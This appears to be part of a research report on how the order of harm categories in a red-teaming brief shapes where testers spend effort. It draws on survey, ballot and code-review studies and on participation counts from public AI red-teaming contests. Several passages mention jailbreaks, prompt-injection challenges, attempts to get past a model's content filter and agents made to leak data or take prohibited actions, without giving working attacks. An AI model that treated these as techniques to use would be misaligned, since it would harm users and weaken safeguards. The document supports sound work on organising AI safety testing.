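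The random score is halfway between the other two, so if the ranking could only be correct or completely backwards, severity order would be the better choice whenever the organiser was more than 50% sure of it. Most mistakes will be smaller than a complete reversal, and an organiser who has only swapped the top two categories still averages 7.33. Over all six possible arrangements of the true weights, the fixed order averages 6.67, the same as shuffling, so by this measure a ranking only has to be better than a guess to beat random order.

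That is a low bar, and I expect a careful threat model to meet it for the gravest harms. Rankings can still contain errors that matter, as OWASP's may have with misinformation. Severity also depends on the product. Microsoft notes that the impact of a chatbot's ungrounded answers varies greatly between applications, so a ranking made for a story-writing tool could be badly wrong for a medical one. The EU code lists several features that can add to a systemic risk, including how fast it unfolds, how hard it is to reverse and whether it sets off other risks. Sensible people could weigh these features differently and produce different rankings.

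Another ten hours of testing may also teach more about a less severe harm than about the most severe one. Ahmad and colleagues say that whether to test manually or use existing benchmarks depends on how good the benchmarks are. If a developer already has a strong automated test for the worst harm, human testers may be more useful elsewhere. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving self-harm images and ways of getting sexual content, neither of which is among the priorities Ahmad and colleagues give for that system. The organiser's weights should therefore reflect the value of testing a harm, which is harder to estimate than its severity.

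The chance of stopping early matters just as much. If testing has an 80% chance of running the full 30 hours and a 10% chance each of stopping at 10 or 20 hours, the averages become 9.5 for a correct ranking, 9.0 for random order and 8.5 for a backwards ranking. If testing always finishes, all three averages are 10. Severity order then has no advantage in coverage, but tired testers can still distort comparisons.

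Companies could make early stops rarer. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers test a new model for a fixed minimum period before using it internally for anything else, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. That would weaken the case for severity order, but individual testers could still stop before finishing the list. Eckman and colleagues observe that a survey ends when the questions run out, whereas people who label data often continue until they choose to stop. Crowdworkers who red-team may do the same.

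### Giving a harm more hours

Testing a harm first doesn't mean giving it more time, and Microsoft's guide treats the two as separate decisions. It advises organisers to choose which harms to prioritise, based on severity, context and other factors, and also to consider how much time each tester spends. An organiser could allot 18, 9 and 3 hours to the three categories in the example and still test them in any order.

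Allotting more hours to a category doesn't ensure that it gets tested if the exercise stops early. If the 18-hour category comes last, testers start it after 12 hours, so a stop at 10 hours leaves it untested. Putting the worst harm first doesn't guarantee it much time either, since testers could spend an hour on it and move on. An organiser who wants it tested both early and at length has to schedule its position and its hours. With enough people, it is simpler to have different testers work on the categories simultaneously, so that no category has to wait for another.

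An organiser can state which harm matters most, or set a timetable for testing, and still shuffle the list. Relying on severity order alone assumes that testers work from the top down, and how much more effort they give to items higher on the list is an empirical question.

A small team could also begin with a quick pass over every category. The example gave no credit for partly tested categories, but the early hours in a category may be more useful than later ones. Suppose the first two hours earn half the category's points, and the other eight earn the rest at a steady rate. Testers could spend two hours on each category, then return to them in order of severity. This averages 8.54 points if the ranking is correct and 7.29 if it is backwards, compared with 8.33 and 5.00 for finishing one category at a time. The quick pass scores higher in both cases, and a backwards ranking lowers its score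 by much less.

These figures assume that switching between harms takes no time, whereas Microsoft advises giving testers time to become familiar with a newly assigned harm. The quick pass would also do badly on harms that take a day of preparation before the first attack works, because testers would find almost nothing in two hours.

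## Does a higher place in a list attract more effort?

Putting the worst harms at the top of a brief helps only if testers put more effort into the categories listed first. Without a direct test on harm categories, the evidence comes from surveys, elections and, more recently, code review, where programmers look for mistakes in each other's work. Being listed first often brings an advantage, but its size varies widely, and many experiments have found none.

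### Why people take the first acceptable option

The main theory of order effects in surveys builds on satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1957 idea of settling for an adequate answer. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied this idea to lists of answers in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, and Krosnick published a more general version of the theory in 1991.

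A careful answer requires people to search their memory and combine what they find into a judgment. People who satisfice do this incompletely or not at all. Those who do it incompletely may choose the first option that seems reasonable, or agree with whatever statement they are shown. Those who skip it may say they don't know, or give every item in a set the same rating. The theory predicts more satisficing when questions are harder and when people have less ability or motivation. Survey respondents often have little motivation, since they lose nothing by giving a merely acceptable answer.

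Red-teamers can take similar shortcuts. A tester may attack the first category that looks workable without considering the others, or reuse a template, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

Whether the theory predicts primacy or recency depends on how people receive the list. For a written list, it predicts primacy. Readers can spend as long as they like on the first option, which then becomes the standard for judging the rest. Thinking hard about an option also tends to bring up reasons to choose it. When readers reach the later options, they are still thinking about the earlier ones, and anyone who is satisficing may already have stopped.

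People who hear a list have much less control than readers over how long they think about each option. Each new option interrupts their thoughts about the one before, and interviewers usually pause longest after the last one, so it gets the most thought. The last option is also the freshest in memory. Testers normally read their brief, so the theory predicts that they will favour the categories listed first, but an organiser who reads the categories aloud at the start of a session could lead them to favour the last ones instead.

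### Choosing from a written list

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for written lists with the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities that a child might have, and asked which three were the most desirable. Some people saw the usual order, which began with good manners, and others saw the same list reversed. The analysis covered 905 people with the usual order and 446 with the reversed one. The table gives the share of people who chose each of the six qualities that moved furthest:

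| Quality | Place in the usual list | Place in the reversed list | Chosen when near the top | Chosen when near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 24.9% | 17.9% |
| Good student | 13 | 1 | 16.4% | 6.5% |

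All six qualities did better near the top of the list, where they averaged 32%, compared with 20% near the bottom. Honesty was the most popular quality in both groups, so order didn't override strong preferences. Good manners, which fewer people felt strongly about, fell from fifth place to eleventh. If the same is true of harm categories, a tester who is very worried about bioweapons will find them wherever they are in the list, and position will matter more for harms that no tester had already planned to test.

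Assignment in the experiment wasn't purely random, and the people who saw the usual order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

All six qualities in the table showed a significant effect among people with no college education and low scores on a vocabulary test, but only one did among people with some college education and high scores. This contrast came partly from a difference in sample sizes, but for four of the six qualities the effect was also substantially larger in the less educated group. This fits the theory, since comparing 13 options should be harder for people with less practice at such tasks.

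The same people then chose the three least important qualities, and this time the list's order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people knew the list better by then and had three fewer options to consider. If they are right, a tester who has used the same brief for a week should be less sensitive to its order than one who has just opened it.

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence about what people read. In a small study, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), *Eye-Tracking Data*, tracked eye movements during a web survey and found that people looked longer at the first few options in a list than at the last few. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, report that about 10% of people in that study never looked at the last two options in a list of 12, and that across questions, 75% to 80% skipped at least one option.

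Galesic and colleagues' respondents were also reluctant to look up definitions that were one click away, and they paid little attention to options that the page initially hid. This may matter more for red-teaming than the order of the visible list. If a brief gives each harm a short name and puts the definition behind a link, some testers will probably guess what the name means.

#### Experiments that found little or nothing

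Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that many earlier experiments had found no order effect. Five years later, *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) still described a field with many apparently inconsistent findings and no clear account of when to expect primacy or recency. The theory explains some of the variation, but an organiser couldn't use it to calculate how much a given brief will skew testing.

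Order matters little in rating scales. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies that reversed the direction of a scale, for example by putting "disagree" first instead of "agree". Average answers differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation in nine of the studies and by about two-thirds in the tenth.

A list of harms is more like the list of child qualities than like a rating scale. Readers who have seen one end of a rating scale can guess what is at the other, but they can't guess the ninth harm category from the first eight, so they miss something if they skip the end of the list.

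### When the same question comes later

Those experiments all involve choosing from a list. But a tester who means to cover every category reaches the last ones with little energy left. Survey researchers study this effect by asking the same questions at different points in the questionnaire.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and put its blocks of questions in random order. People answered later questions faster, wrote shorter answers to open-ended ones, and gave more uniform ratings. Since the order was random, the topics of the questions can't explain these differences. The shorter written answers matter most here, because a tester also has to come up with text and type it.

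In two experiments, one with eye-tracking, Neuert (2024), in *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, found lower data quality when a question came at the end of the questionnaire. *Respondents Attention and Response Behavior in Web Survey*, a conference abstract, describes a similar experiment in which 130 people rated eight statements about impulsive behaviour at either the beginning or the end of a survey. The experiment recorded their answers and how long they looked at the statements.

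The pattern also appears in telephone surveys. In *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, Roberts and Eva used an experiment in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland with interviews of about 30, 45 and 60 minutes. They concluded that data quality was lower for later questions.

However, the damage from a longer task can be small. *Surely Shorter is Better?* compared two versions of the 2021 European Social Survey in Austria, one designed to take about 50 minutes and the other about 35. The shorter version had a slightly, though significantly, higher response rate, but the comparison found no similar difference in the make-up of the sample or the quality of the data. The work a tester does in the last 15 minutes of a longer session may therefore still be useful.

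In one way, these studies are a better guide to red-teaming than the experiments on single questions. Choosing from a card takes seconds, but these surveys lasted about as long as the 30 to 50 minutes that crowdsourced testers often spend on a task. However, a survey usually asks everyone the questions in a set order, whereas a tester might start at the bottom of the brief and be tired by the time they reach the top. The evidence is about questions late in a session, so it applies to categories late in a list only if testers follow the list's order.

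### Voters and the first name on the ballot

An election is closer to red-teaming than a survey is in two respects, since voters can go straight to any name on a ballot and their choice has consequences. California has randomised the order of candidates for statewide offices since 1975, using a lottery that shuffles the alphabet. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) uses this randomisation to study elections from 1978 to 2002.

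In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates, but it did help minor-party candidates. In primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being first, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote. In nonpartisan races, the gain was about three percentage points.

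This pattern probably occurs because a party label lets voters choose without reading the whole list. When the label doesn't help, more of them choose by position. In *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that larger effects in minor races make sense, but he is more doubtful about large effects in major ones. Ballot order would have had to cause a swing of 1.2% to decide Florida's vote in the 2016 presidential election, and his best guess was that the real effect was smaller.

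Page breaks may also matter. California's 2003 recall election had so many candidates that they filled several pages. In *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, Ho and Imai estimated that a place on the first page significantly raised the vote for more than 40% of the minor candidates but made no significant difference to the top two. In a long brief, categories on the second page or below the edge of the screen could likewise attract less effort.

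Some harm categories are well known, as the top two candidates in the recall election were. Most testers will have heard of bioweapons and hate speech and will have opinions about whether to test them. Far fewer will have an opinion about "Value Chain and Component Integration", the last entry in NIST's list. The ballot evidence suggests that a higher place in a list will attract little extra effort to the well-known harms and more to the obscure ones.

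The gains in California suggest that the effect of list order may be small. If ten harm categories would otherwise get 10% of the attempts each, a gain of three percentage points would give the top category 13 of every 100 attempts. That is worth correcting if it takes no extra effort, but an organiser might never notice it. The average difference of nearly 12 points in the list of child qualities would be much easier to notice.

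Voters who rank several candidates are a little closer to testers planning a session than voters who choose only one. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* covers mayoral and congressional elections from 2022. Voters seemed less sensitive to particular positions, but the ballot's design still influenced them, because some ranked the candidates in a pattern that followed the layout, much like a tester who simply works down the page.

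### Looking for mistakes in code

Code review is the best available comparison for red-teaming because reviewers look for faults, whereas survey respondents and voters say what they think or want. A programmer submits a change that may affect several files, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. Popular tools such as GitHub show the files in alphabetical order.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) began with 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. About 27,000 of the changes had received at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files that appeared later tended to get fewer comments, with a rank correlation of –0.20 between position and number of comments. The correlation was –0.15 for the first version of each change alone.

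Alphabetical order isn't random, so the files at the end may differ from those at the start. Test files, for instance, often come late in the alphabet and get fewer comments anyway. Fregnan and colleagues therefore controlled for whether a file was a test, how many lines had changed and how many people had commented. Even with these controls, the odds of getting any comment in their model are about a quarter lower for the last of five files than for the first. But the odds for a test file are about half those for other files, so a file's contents could matter more than its position.

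Comments are also an imperfect measure of effort. A reviewer who sees the same mistake in four files may comment on the first and ask the author to fix the rest. That would make early files look better reviewed than they were. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 of the changes and found such comments in eight, which is probably too few to explain the whole pattern.

#### The experiment with planted defects

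Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a file's position causes reviewers to miss defects. They wrote a change to five short files and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. In half of the design, they swapped these two files. Reviewers weren't told about the defects and worked in an online tool that resembled the ones they normally use. Of the 106 people in the final analysis, 72 were software developers.

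One defect was a missed corner case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels two to four, but the code left out level two. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the mistake, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it were 64% lower in last place, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011).

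The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for Britain. When it was in the first file, 26 of 50 reviewers found it (52%), compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it was in the last. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.346).

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects demand different amounts of thought. To find the missed corner case, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they don't match. The missing break is a familiar pattern that a reviewer can spot without understanding what the code is for. One reviewer who found it said they always check for it because they had made the same mistake before.

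The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, although the explanation fits satisficing theory well, since harder tasks should suffer more. The effect was significant for the corner case and not for the missing break, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between them could be due to chance. The result for the missing break is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect for the corner case. Across both defects, reviewers found 57% of those in first place and 40% of those in last place.

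If the explanation is right, coming last in a brief should weaken inventive attacks more than stock ones. A tired tester can still paste in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets models to ignore their rules. Working out how a medical chatbot might mislead a frightened patient takes more thought, so it should suffer more if that category comes last.

The tool also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes, so reviewers did not ignore the last file. The researchers had already excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. This was reasonable, but it removed the people most likely to settle for a good-enough review, and the effect might have been larger with them included.

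#### Does file order matter in practice?

A much larger study found only a weak association between file order and the bugs that reviewers missed. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 changes from 182 projects and counted a file as buggy if the next change to it included a bug fix. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were buggy, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. On average, buggy files appeared only 0.044 standard deviations later in the list than other files.

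Even this small difference may not be caused by order. Only a very large change has a thirtieth file, and files in changes of more than 20 files had a high rate of bugs (over 59%) wherever they were in the list. Rahman and colleagues describe their results as an association, not causation. The measure is also rough, since a file may need a fix for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. The study is therefore weak evidence for an effect, but it isn't strong evidence against one. It suggests that the large effect on one defect in Fregnan's experiment doesn't lead to a large difference in the quality of finished software.

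List length was more clearly associated with attention. Each extra file in a change went with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would get a comment. If that rate held over ten extra files, the odds would fall by about 60%. Adding categories to a brief without adding time is likely to have a similar effect on each category, and shuffling their order won't prevent it.

Many reviewers don't follow the list. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined the orders that reviewers use on GitHub. As Rahman and colleagues report, 44.6% departed from alphabetical order. Some began with the largest changes, others with the files that best matched the description of the change, and others with the tests. Experienced red-teamers probably have similar habits, such as starting with whatever broke the previous model. These habits would weaken the list's effect, but they could easily make testing uneven in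 other ways.

### From a survey answer to an hour-long attack

A category's position changes how much testing it gets only if testers notice the top of the list more, start there, and keep testing there longer than they otherwise would. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

Testers will probably notice the top of the list more, at least at first. The eye-tracking results come from people glancing at a question in a web survey, whereas a tester may study the brief for ten minutes and go back to it during the session. That extra reading should shrink the difference in attention between the top and the rest of the list. Keeping the list on the screen beside the chatbot would shrink it further, because the tester wouldn't have to rely on a first impression.

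Whether testers start with the category they noticed first depends on their other reasons for choosing. A fraud specialist will probably look for fraud, much as a loyal party voter looks for the party's candidate. General ability seems to protect less against the effect of order. Krosnick and Alwin's better-educated respondents showed a weaker effect, but the study measured schooling and vocabulary, not knowledge of children. Most reviewers in Fregnan's experiment were developers doing a familiar kind of task, and position still affected how many found one of the two defects. A capable tester with no views about ten unfamiliar harms may well start with the first one listed.

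Surveys and ballots can't show whether starting with a category means testing it more, because a respondent or voter chooses only once, whereas a tester chooses again after every attack. Suppose a brief has ten categories, and being at the top doubles a category's chance of being the tester's first choice, from 10% to 20%. If each tester makes twelve short attacks and position affects only the first choice, the top category gets 10.8% of all attacks, barely more than the 10% it would get without the bias. If each tester spends the whole session on a single long attack, the top category gets 20% of the effort.

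A tester about to spend an hour attacking one harm has good reason to choose it carefully, which should weaken the order effect. But the session then depends on that single choice, with no later choices to offset any bias in it. Five testers who each make one hour-long attack could also miss half of a ten-category list even if none of them were biased.

Testers also get feedback, unlike survey respondents. The results of their first few attempts could influence what they test next more than the order of the list does, unless an early success keeps them in the top category.

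A drop in the quality of late attempts is more likely to carry over to red-teaming than a difference in their number. The survey experiments with randomly placed questions and the code-review experiment both support this, and both involve tasks that last more than a few seconds. If testers work from the top down, the last categories may get as many prompts as the first, but shorter and less inventive ones. A count of attempts would then show even coverage despite the drop in quality.

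How testers are paid could strengthen or weaken the effect of list order. Testers who earn a fixed sum per conversation gain by finishing quickly, and choosing the first workable category saves time. Hourly pay removes that pressure, though it doesn't make testers care about the result. A bounty for each failure should make list order matter less, because testers then have a reason to look for the weakest category wherever it is in the list. But they may crowd into that category, which gives worse coverage than a mild preference for the top of the list.

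The order effect should be largest for newcomers who have one short session, a long list of unfamiliar harms and no feedback on which attacks work. It should be small for specialists who have weeks with the model and know what they want to try. Telling testers to try every category would make it less likely that the last ones are skipped, but it might also encourage them to work straight down the list, so they would be tired when they reached the same categories each time.

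Organisers probably can't measure the strength of the effect by asking testers. In Fregnan's experiment, position affected whether reviewers found the corner-case defect, but 73% of them said it had not. When developers were asked a more general question in an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64% of the 1,355 respondents were concerned or unsure about whether the default file order might make them miss bugs. People seem readier to accept that order affects reviewers in general than that it has just affected them, so an organiser needs a record of what each tester saw and what they did next.

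## How testers spread their effort in recorded exercises

Organisers of several public red-teaming contests have published counts of what contestants did. These counts are more relevant here than data from surveys or ballots because they come from people attacking AI models. None of these organisers is known to have varied the order of the challenges, however, so the counts can show that effort was uneven but not why.

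### The 21 challenges at DEF CON 2023

The most detailed counts come from the August 2023 contest at DEF CON, which SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges. Each challenge named one failure to look for, and contestants chose which ones to try. The table keeps the order of the slides:

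| Place on slides | Challenge | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit card | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| 2 | A.I. sentience | 1,237 | 7.1% |
| 3 | Bad math | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| 4 | Citizen rights misinformation | 275 | 1.6% |
| 5 | Contradictions | 666 | 3.8% |
| 6 | Defamatory information | 566 | 3.2% |
| 7 | Demographic negative biases | 773 | 4.4% |
| 8 | Demographic stereotypes | 720 | 4.1% |
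| 9 | Economic misinformation | 537 | 3.1% |
| 10 | Geographic misinformation | 1,069 | 6.1% |
| 11 | Human rights violations | 529 | 3.0% |
| 12 | Known prompt injection | 643 | 3.7% |
| 13 | Legal misinformation | 435 | 2.5% |
| 14 | Multilingual inconsistencies | 414 | 2.4% |
| 15 | Overcorrection | 191 | 1.1% |
| 16 | Political misinformation | 741 | 4.2% |
| 17 | Surveillance | 1,114 | 6.4% |
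| 18 | Unknown prompt injection | 678 | 3.9% |
| 19 | User security practices | 605 | 3.5% |
| 20 | Network / information security | 1,378 | 7.9% |
| 21 | A.I. knowledge misinformation | 880 | 5.0% |

The most popular challenge, getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew twelve times as many conversations as the least popular, overcorrection. Overcorrection means treating similar questions differently while trying to be fair to a minority group. The top six challenges drew 50.5% of all conversations. An even split would have given each challenge about 832 conversations.

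The effective number of categories, worked out from counts instead of shares, is the squared total divided by the sum of the squared counts:

effective number = 17,469² / (2,350² + 1,668² + … + 191²) = 305,165,961 / 19,600,951 ≈ 15.6.

The contestants spread their conversations about as widely as if they had divided them equally among 15 or 16 of the 21 challenges. Coverage was better than the twelvefold gap suggests, because most challenges were in the middle and all were tested.

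As a group, the contestants covered the board fairly well because different people chose different challenges. The totals work out to 7.8 conversations per contestant, so the average contestant can't have tried more than about a third of the board. (The slides give 3.82 conversations per user, which doesn't match their totals, but they label the data as initial.)

In STAR's comparison, about 25% of the sampled DEF CON conversations fell into clusters on personal data and passwords. Contestants were probably also following the contest's list of challenges here, since the challenges on credit cards, network security and user security practices accounted for 24.8% of all its conversations. The clusters are therefore weak evidence about what testers do when they can choose what to test.

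### Did the order cause the gap?

Popularity was only weakly related to the order of the 21 challenges on the slides. The rank correlation between an early place and popularity was about 0.13, where 1 would mean that popularity followed the list exactly. With so few challenges, a correlation that small could easily be chance. The first three challenges drew 30% of the conversations, about twice what an even split would give them, which is consistent with a primacy effect. But the fourth was the second least popular, and the twentieth was the third most popular.

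The slides may not match what contestants saw, either. After the credit card, they list 18 entries alphabetically and then add two more. Contestants worked from a game board in the style of the quiz show Jeopardy, according to KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* (2023), but the slides and press reports don't give its full layout. A grid also has no obvious first square, since a reader might start at the top left, scan the top row, or go straight to the squares with the most points. If the board arranged challenges by points, as Jeopardy boards do, contestants could also have seen from a challenge's position how hard the organisers thought it was.

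Even if the credit card was listed first, its position probably explains only part of its lead. Its share was 8.7 percentage points above an even split. In California's nonpartisan races, being listed first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by about three points. If contestants respond to position as voters do, a gain of that size would account for roughly a third of the credit card's excess.

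#### Difficulty and ease of proof

Easy challenges seem to have been popular. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers says that contestants could complete challenges like the credit card and bad math, the two most popular, in a single turn with any model. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for bad math, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Of those three challenges, bad math also had the most conversations and legal misinformation the fewest.

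Legal misinformation is a problem for this explanation, though. It drew only about half the average number of conversations, even though judges accepted its submissions at close to the contest-wide rate of 42% (2,702 of 6,384). Acceptance is also a rough measure of difficulty, because contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had worked and left out nearly two-thirds of the total.

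Some failures are easier to prove than others. Judges could check a credit card number against the hidden one, but contestants claiming overcorrection had to show inconsistent answers about a majority and a minority group. The challenges on citizen rights, defamation and economic misinformation required information that judges could verify on Wikipedia, and each drew fewer conversations than average. Contestants may have avoided these challenges because the work was tedious to document, or for other reasons.

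Judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a contestant who tried to get a chatbot to call one group of people less valuable than another. The chatbot rated doctors as more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges could not agree on whether this qualified. That challenge still drew 773 conversations, close to the average, so the risk of a dispute with the judges can't have deterred many people.

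#### Points and personal interests

Press reports give only a few of the point values. KQED reported that contestants earned 20 points for getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation or defame a celebrity, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. If the 50-point task was "demographic negative biases", it drew only 4% more conversations than political misinformation, though it was worth two and a half times as many points. Contestants may not have cared much about points, or the extra points may have roughly made up for extra difficulty, but three values aren't enough to tell.

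Contestants also brought their own concerns. The leader of an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa asked a chatbot about Oklahoma's history because a state law restricts how schools teach it. A native German speaker compared answers in English and German. Someone who worked on child exploitation got a chatbot to invent a law about it. CyberScoop interviewed these contestants, who would probably have pursued their subjects wherever the board had put them. Their accounts are anecdotes, and reporters look for contestants with a good story.

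#### People or repeat attempts?

The conversation counts combine how many people chose a challenge with how many times each person tried it. The credit card challenge had more conversations (2,350) than the contest had contestants (2,244), so some people must have tried it more than once. Part of the twelvefold gap could therefore come from repeated attempts. Position is most likely to influence where people start, so counting each contestant's first challenge would show its effect much better than these totals.

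That count may be possible. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers released the conversations as a dataset. If the dataset identifies contestants and gives times, a researcher could work out each person's route through the board. The researcher would still need the board's layout to relate those routes to position.

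### Effort without a menu of harms

Testers spread their effort unevenly even when they had no list of challenges to choose from. In its 2022 brief, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave example topics, encouraged creativity, and told them to avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Workers wrote down their plan before each conversation and typically covered five topics in a set of five conversations.

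When reviewers tagged a sample of the attacks, the five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. Several of the common tags are close in meaning to "obnoxious" and "offensive", words used in the brief, so its wording may have influenced workers as much as a list of risk categories would. But Ganguli and colleagues did not try a different wording, and many people would think of insults first anyway.

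Roughly 50 workers, about 15% of the total, made about 80% of the attacks. The effective-number formula works for people as well as for categories. Even if those 50 had all made the same number of attacks as each other, and so had the other 274, the effective number of workers would be only 77. Shuffling a list may therefore not cancel out order effects. If a few prolific workers happen to see privacy first, the orders they were shown will dominate the totals, however many other people take part.

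#### DEF CON's open format in 2024

A year after the 21 challenges, DEF CON hosted a much more open contest, in which the organisers deliberately gave little direction. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people prepared 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Contestants had to show that a flaw was significant, provide evidence and explain how the flaw violated the model's documentation. Since the documentation said the model supported all common uses, they had a very wide choice of targets.

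The "vast majority" of submissions to the 2024 contest concerned the model's content filter, and most tried to get past its safeguards and draw out harmful output. McGregor and colleagues connect this to DEF CON attendees' interest in how control systems work. Effort was clearly uneven even without a harm list, but there is no count by harm category to compare with the 2023 figures. The task had also changed. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) says the 2023 contest focused on prompt challenges open to a broad public, while the 2024 contest simulated a realistic evaluation.

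Payment probably influenced what contestants did. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for evidence of a systematic flaw. Contestants responded by submitting many jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, but after several discussions with the judges he turned to systematic flaws and went on to earn $2,350. He is only one contestant, and the discussions may have influenced him as much as the money did.

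The format also let a participant with a background in policy research find a problem that a list might have missed. The participant noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse using the model for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, sometimes incorrectly. The developers then changed the documentation to rule out that use.

### Contests that reward breadth

Organisers can also use scoring rules to spread effort. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest on AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a calendar or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They tried to make the models produce 44 specific behaviours in four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting unauthorised objectives,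 giving prohibited information and taking prohibited actions.

According to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, contestants got no extra points for producing the same behaviour in the same model twice. This gave them a reason to move on after each success. The top five contestants each finished with 924 successes, which equals 44 behaviours times 21 models and was probably close to the maximum. The order of the list can hardly have affected which behaviours these five covered, though it may have affected which they reached first.

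The rule that repeat successes earn nothing may also have sent effort towards harder targets. Gray Swan (2025) published the number of chats with each model. Excluding two models that joined late, the ten with the lowest attack success rates averaged about 100,700 chats, and the other ten about 74,200. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because under this rule extra chats with a model tend to lower its success rate. At DEF CON 2023, by contrast, the easiest challenges seem to have been the most popular. The Gray Swan counts show how people divided their effort among models, which may differ from how they divided it among harms.

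The organisers released the 44 behaviours in four waves, a week apart, which ordered them by time rather than by page layout. If the early behaviours stayed open until the end, contestants had about four weeks to work on the first wave and one week for the last. The two models that joined late drew 13,958 and 35,350 chats, far fewer than the average of about 87,000 for the other twenty. Gray Swan's results do not include attempts per behaviour or per wave, so they can't show whether later behaviours also received fewer attempts. Any such comparison would have to allow for the number of days each behaviour was available.

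In Singapore's 2026 contest, points instead depended on how often people solved each challenge, according to IMDA, the government agency behind it (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Rarely solved challenges were presumably worth more, which would draw skilled contestants away from the easy ones. The contest had over 80 participants and seven challenges, each labelled easy, medium or hard by the organisers and all about getting applications to leak data. IMDA gave no counts per challenge in its initial observations and planned a full report for later in 2026.

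Raw counts of effort can be misleading, as one of IMDA's examples shows. A participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract data from an application in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer with a simple question. Nearly all of the participant's time and attempts went into English, but the testing was still about as even as it could be, because it continued in both languages until the application failed.

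### What a log would need to record

Contest logs often record attacks in detail. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes 137,063 chats, each with its messages, the model, the defence under attack and the attacking team. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a log from Crucible, a platform for security challenges, with each query's text, time and outcome. These details help show where testers put their effort, but to test for an order effect, a researcher also has to know what was on the screen when testers made their choices.

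| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The order and layout each tester saw, including page breaks | Each category's position |
| The points and difficulty labels on display at the time | Whether testers were responding to rewards or warnings |
| Every category a tester opened, with times, even if they sent nothing | Where testers started and how long they stayed |
| An anonymous code for each tester | Whether a high count means many people or many repeat attempts |
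| The result the tester saw after each attempt | Whether success or failure made them move on |
| When and why the session ended | Which categories they had no time to reach |

Testers don't always move on when they fail. On Crucible, users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. A hard category near the top of a list could therefore take up much of a session. It would also help to ask testers, before they see the list, which harms they plan to look for, since those plans may explain many of their choices.

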